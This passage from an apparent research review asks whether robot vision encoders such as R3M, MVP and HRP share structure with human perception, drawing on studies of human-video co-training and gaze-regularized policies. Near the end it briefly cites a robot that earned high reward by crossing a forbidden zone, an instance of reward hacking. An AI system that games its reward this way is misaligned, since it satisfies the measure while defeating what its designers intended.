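These gaps are far too large to be noise, since the standard errors are only 6 or 7 points. HRP's labels raised the Ego4D encoder's score by up to 20 points, which suggests that the encoder started at a little over 50% and that learning object names made it worse. In a separate test, removing either the wrist or the object loss hurt all three encoders that Srirama and colleagues tried. Removing the contact loss clearly affected only one, perhaps because the contact labels are noisy.

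However, people also care about things they don't touch. Someone carrying coffee around a laptop never touches the laptop, so it gets no contact point or box. The wrist loss could help if people in the videos steer around laptops, but HRP's tests measure only task success, so they can't show whether it helps.

The labels also gave limited protection against distractors. When Srirama and colleagues added a carrot and a bowl to the stacking task, success with the HRP version of the Ego4D encoder fell from 77% to 40%. The ordinary version scored 15% with the distractors. With the ImageNet encoder, both versions scored 40%. These figures have standard errors of 11 to 15 points. Because the encoders weren't frozen, the results are a comparison of starting points for fine-tuning.

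### People and robots at the same stage of a task

*Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) appears to offer better evidence of a representation that people and robots share. Fang and colleagues trained a policy jointly on recordings of people and on simulated robots doing the same task. The policy learned to predict hand poses from the recordings and robot actions from the simulations. They then fine-tuned it on 80 real-robot episodes per task.

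Before that fine-tuning, they examined the encoder's features for the task of stacking two bowls. They took 20 frames from each of 25 episodes of people, simulated robots and the real robot, and plotted the features with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. With ImageNet features, frames from the same episode clustered together, with no sign of how far the task had progressed. After joint training, frames from all three sources lined up by task progress, although the encoder had not been trained on any images of the real robot.

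The encoder had evidently learned something that carries over from human hands to grippers. But it had also been trained to predict movements in this task, and because the next movement depends on whether the first bowl is already in place, that training may have taught it to track progress. People also care about more than progress. A cup halfway across the desk is at the same stage on either route, so the two routes could line up perfectly in such a plot.

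The plot doesn't include R3M, which would have been a natural comparison because its loss uses time order. Fang and colleagues did replace hand-pose prediction with an R3M-style loss that uses only the images. The success rate for stacking bowls in new scenes fell from 75% to 40%, with 20 trials per version. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would arise about 5% of the time.

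Some of the benefit of human recordings may come from their varied backgrounds, which can help an encoder work in a new room regardless of what it learns about people. When Fang and colleagues removed that variety from the recordings, success against new backgrounds fell from 80% to 20%.

### Where people look

Eye tracking can show which parts of a scene a person is using. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded where 20 operators looked on the robot's own camera images during 12,000 demonstrations. If G_j is the share of a person's gaze on patch j, and S_j is the share of the model's attention on it, the mismatch is

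D = Σ G_j log(G_j / S_j)

If a person carrying coffee spends 80% of the time looking at the cup and 20% looking at the laptop, a model that divides its attention the same way has a mismatch of 0. A model that gives the cup 80% but the laptop only 2% has a mismatch of 0.2 × log(10) = 0.46. Unlike a success rate, this score reflects the model's neglect of the laptop, as long as people glance at the laptop.

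Pani and colleagues used the mismatch as a training loss for π0.5, with a weight of 0.001. Over 18 real tasks with 100 trials each, average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. It rose from 55.8% to 66.8% in familiar set-ups and from 40.3% to 50.3% when objects moved, looked different or had distractors beside them. Gaze training made the policy only slightly less sensitive to these changes. When the scene changed, the policy kept 75% of its familiar-scene success with gaze training and 72% without it.

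Where the gaze falls seems to matter. On six of the tasks, the ordinary model averaged 59.5%, and training on real gaze raised this to 73.5%. Training on gaze predicted by another network gave 67.2%, on the centre of the image 55.5%, and on a target spread evenly over the image 49.5%. But imitating gaze more closely wasn't always better. Raising the weight on gaze to 0.01 gave 58.0%, and raising it to 10 gave 38.0%.

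In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) found the same pattern on LIBERO using only predicted gaze. Average success rose from 82.0% to 90.8% with the smallest weight on the gaze penalty and fell to 41.6% with the largest. The drop may occur because a policy needs to attend to things an operator barely looks at, or because such a heavy penalty outweighs the loss for choosing the right actions.

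Both papers include pictures in which the ordinary model's attention is scattered and the gaze-trained model's is on the relevant objects. Neither paper's main results include a score for how closely the ordinary model's attention followed human gaze, although one could be calculated with the formula above. Both papers use vision-language-action models, whose attention depends on the instruction, so the results don't apply directly to frozen R3M or MVP features. VisaRL, a method described in *Gaze on the Prize* (2025), is closer to the encoders discussed here. It pretrains an encoder on maps in which people have marked the important parts of each image, and this improved robot control. Because VisaRL also uses human attention for training, it doesn't show how well an ordinary encoder already matches human attention.

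### Human-like structure or a by-product?

These results may mean that captions and videos of people give an encoder human-like structure. Another possibility is that an encoder keeps whatever helps to predict the order of frames or the missing pixels, and any overlap with what people care about is a by-product.

R3M did worse without captions, mainly on the hand tasks. This is the best support for the first reading, but better performance doesn't show that the features are more human-like. HRP, gaze training and the joint training by Fang and colleagues show that information about human behaviour can improve a policy, but they supply it as explicit labels. R3M, MVP and VIP had no such labels. HRP improved even a masked autoencoder that had already trained on Ego4D frames. This suggests that training on footage of people isn't enough for an encoder to learn about hands and the objects they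 use, because labels derived from the same kind of footage should otherwise have added little.

In heatmaps from Jiang and colleagues, MVP responded to the table instead of the gripper and objects in one task, and R3M did much the same in another. When they retrained R3M on robot videos, its heatmaps matched the gripper and objects better and the policies that used it improved. Training on videos that resembled the test scenes apparently helped more than training on videos of people, though the earlier doubts about R3M's scores in this study apply here too.

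The second reading fits the robot that earned high rewards by going through the forbidden zone, the drop Fang and colleagues saw with an R3M-style loss, and R3M's and MVP's poor rankings for cups, forks and chips. But it goes too far if it means that the encoders contain nothing else. The ImageNet network that RAPL builds on was not trained to order frames in time or fill in missing pixels, yet one linear layer was enough to extract a preference that nobody had in mind when training it. MVP's loss covers the laptop's pixels along with everything else on the desk, so MVP may well represent the laptop.

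The evidence therefore favours the second reading for what stands out in an embedding. It doesn't settle what the embedding contains.

None of these studies compares human similarity judgements with the embedding distances of unmodified R3M, MVP or VIP, or newer encoders such as DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2. Shape bias and emergent segmentation resemble aspects of human vision, and a state-prediction score could include the laptop's position, but measuring these doesn't involve asking people to judge a robot's behaviour.

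Researchers could test this directly, without training a policy, by filming a robot carrying coffee by both routes under different lighting, asking people which videos are alike, and counting how often the distances between each encoder's features match their answers. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of the agreement rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points. They could then train a linear probe to recover the route from the same features, and test it on desks and lighting that weren't in its training data. If agreement were low but the probe were accurate, that would mean the features contain the route but it has little effect on the distances between them.
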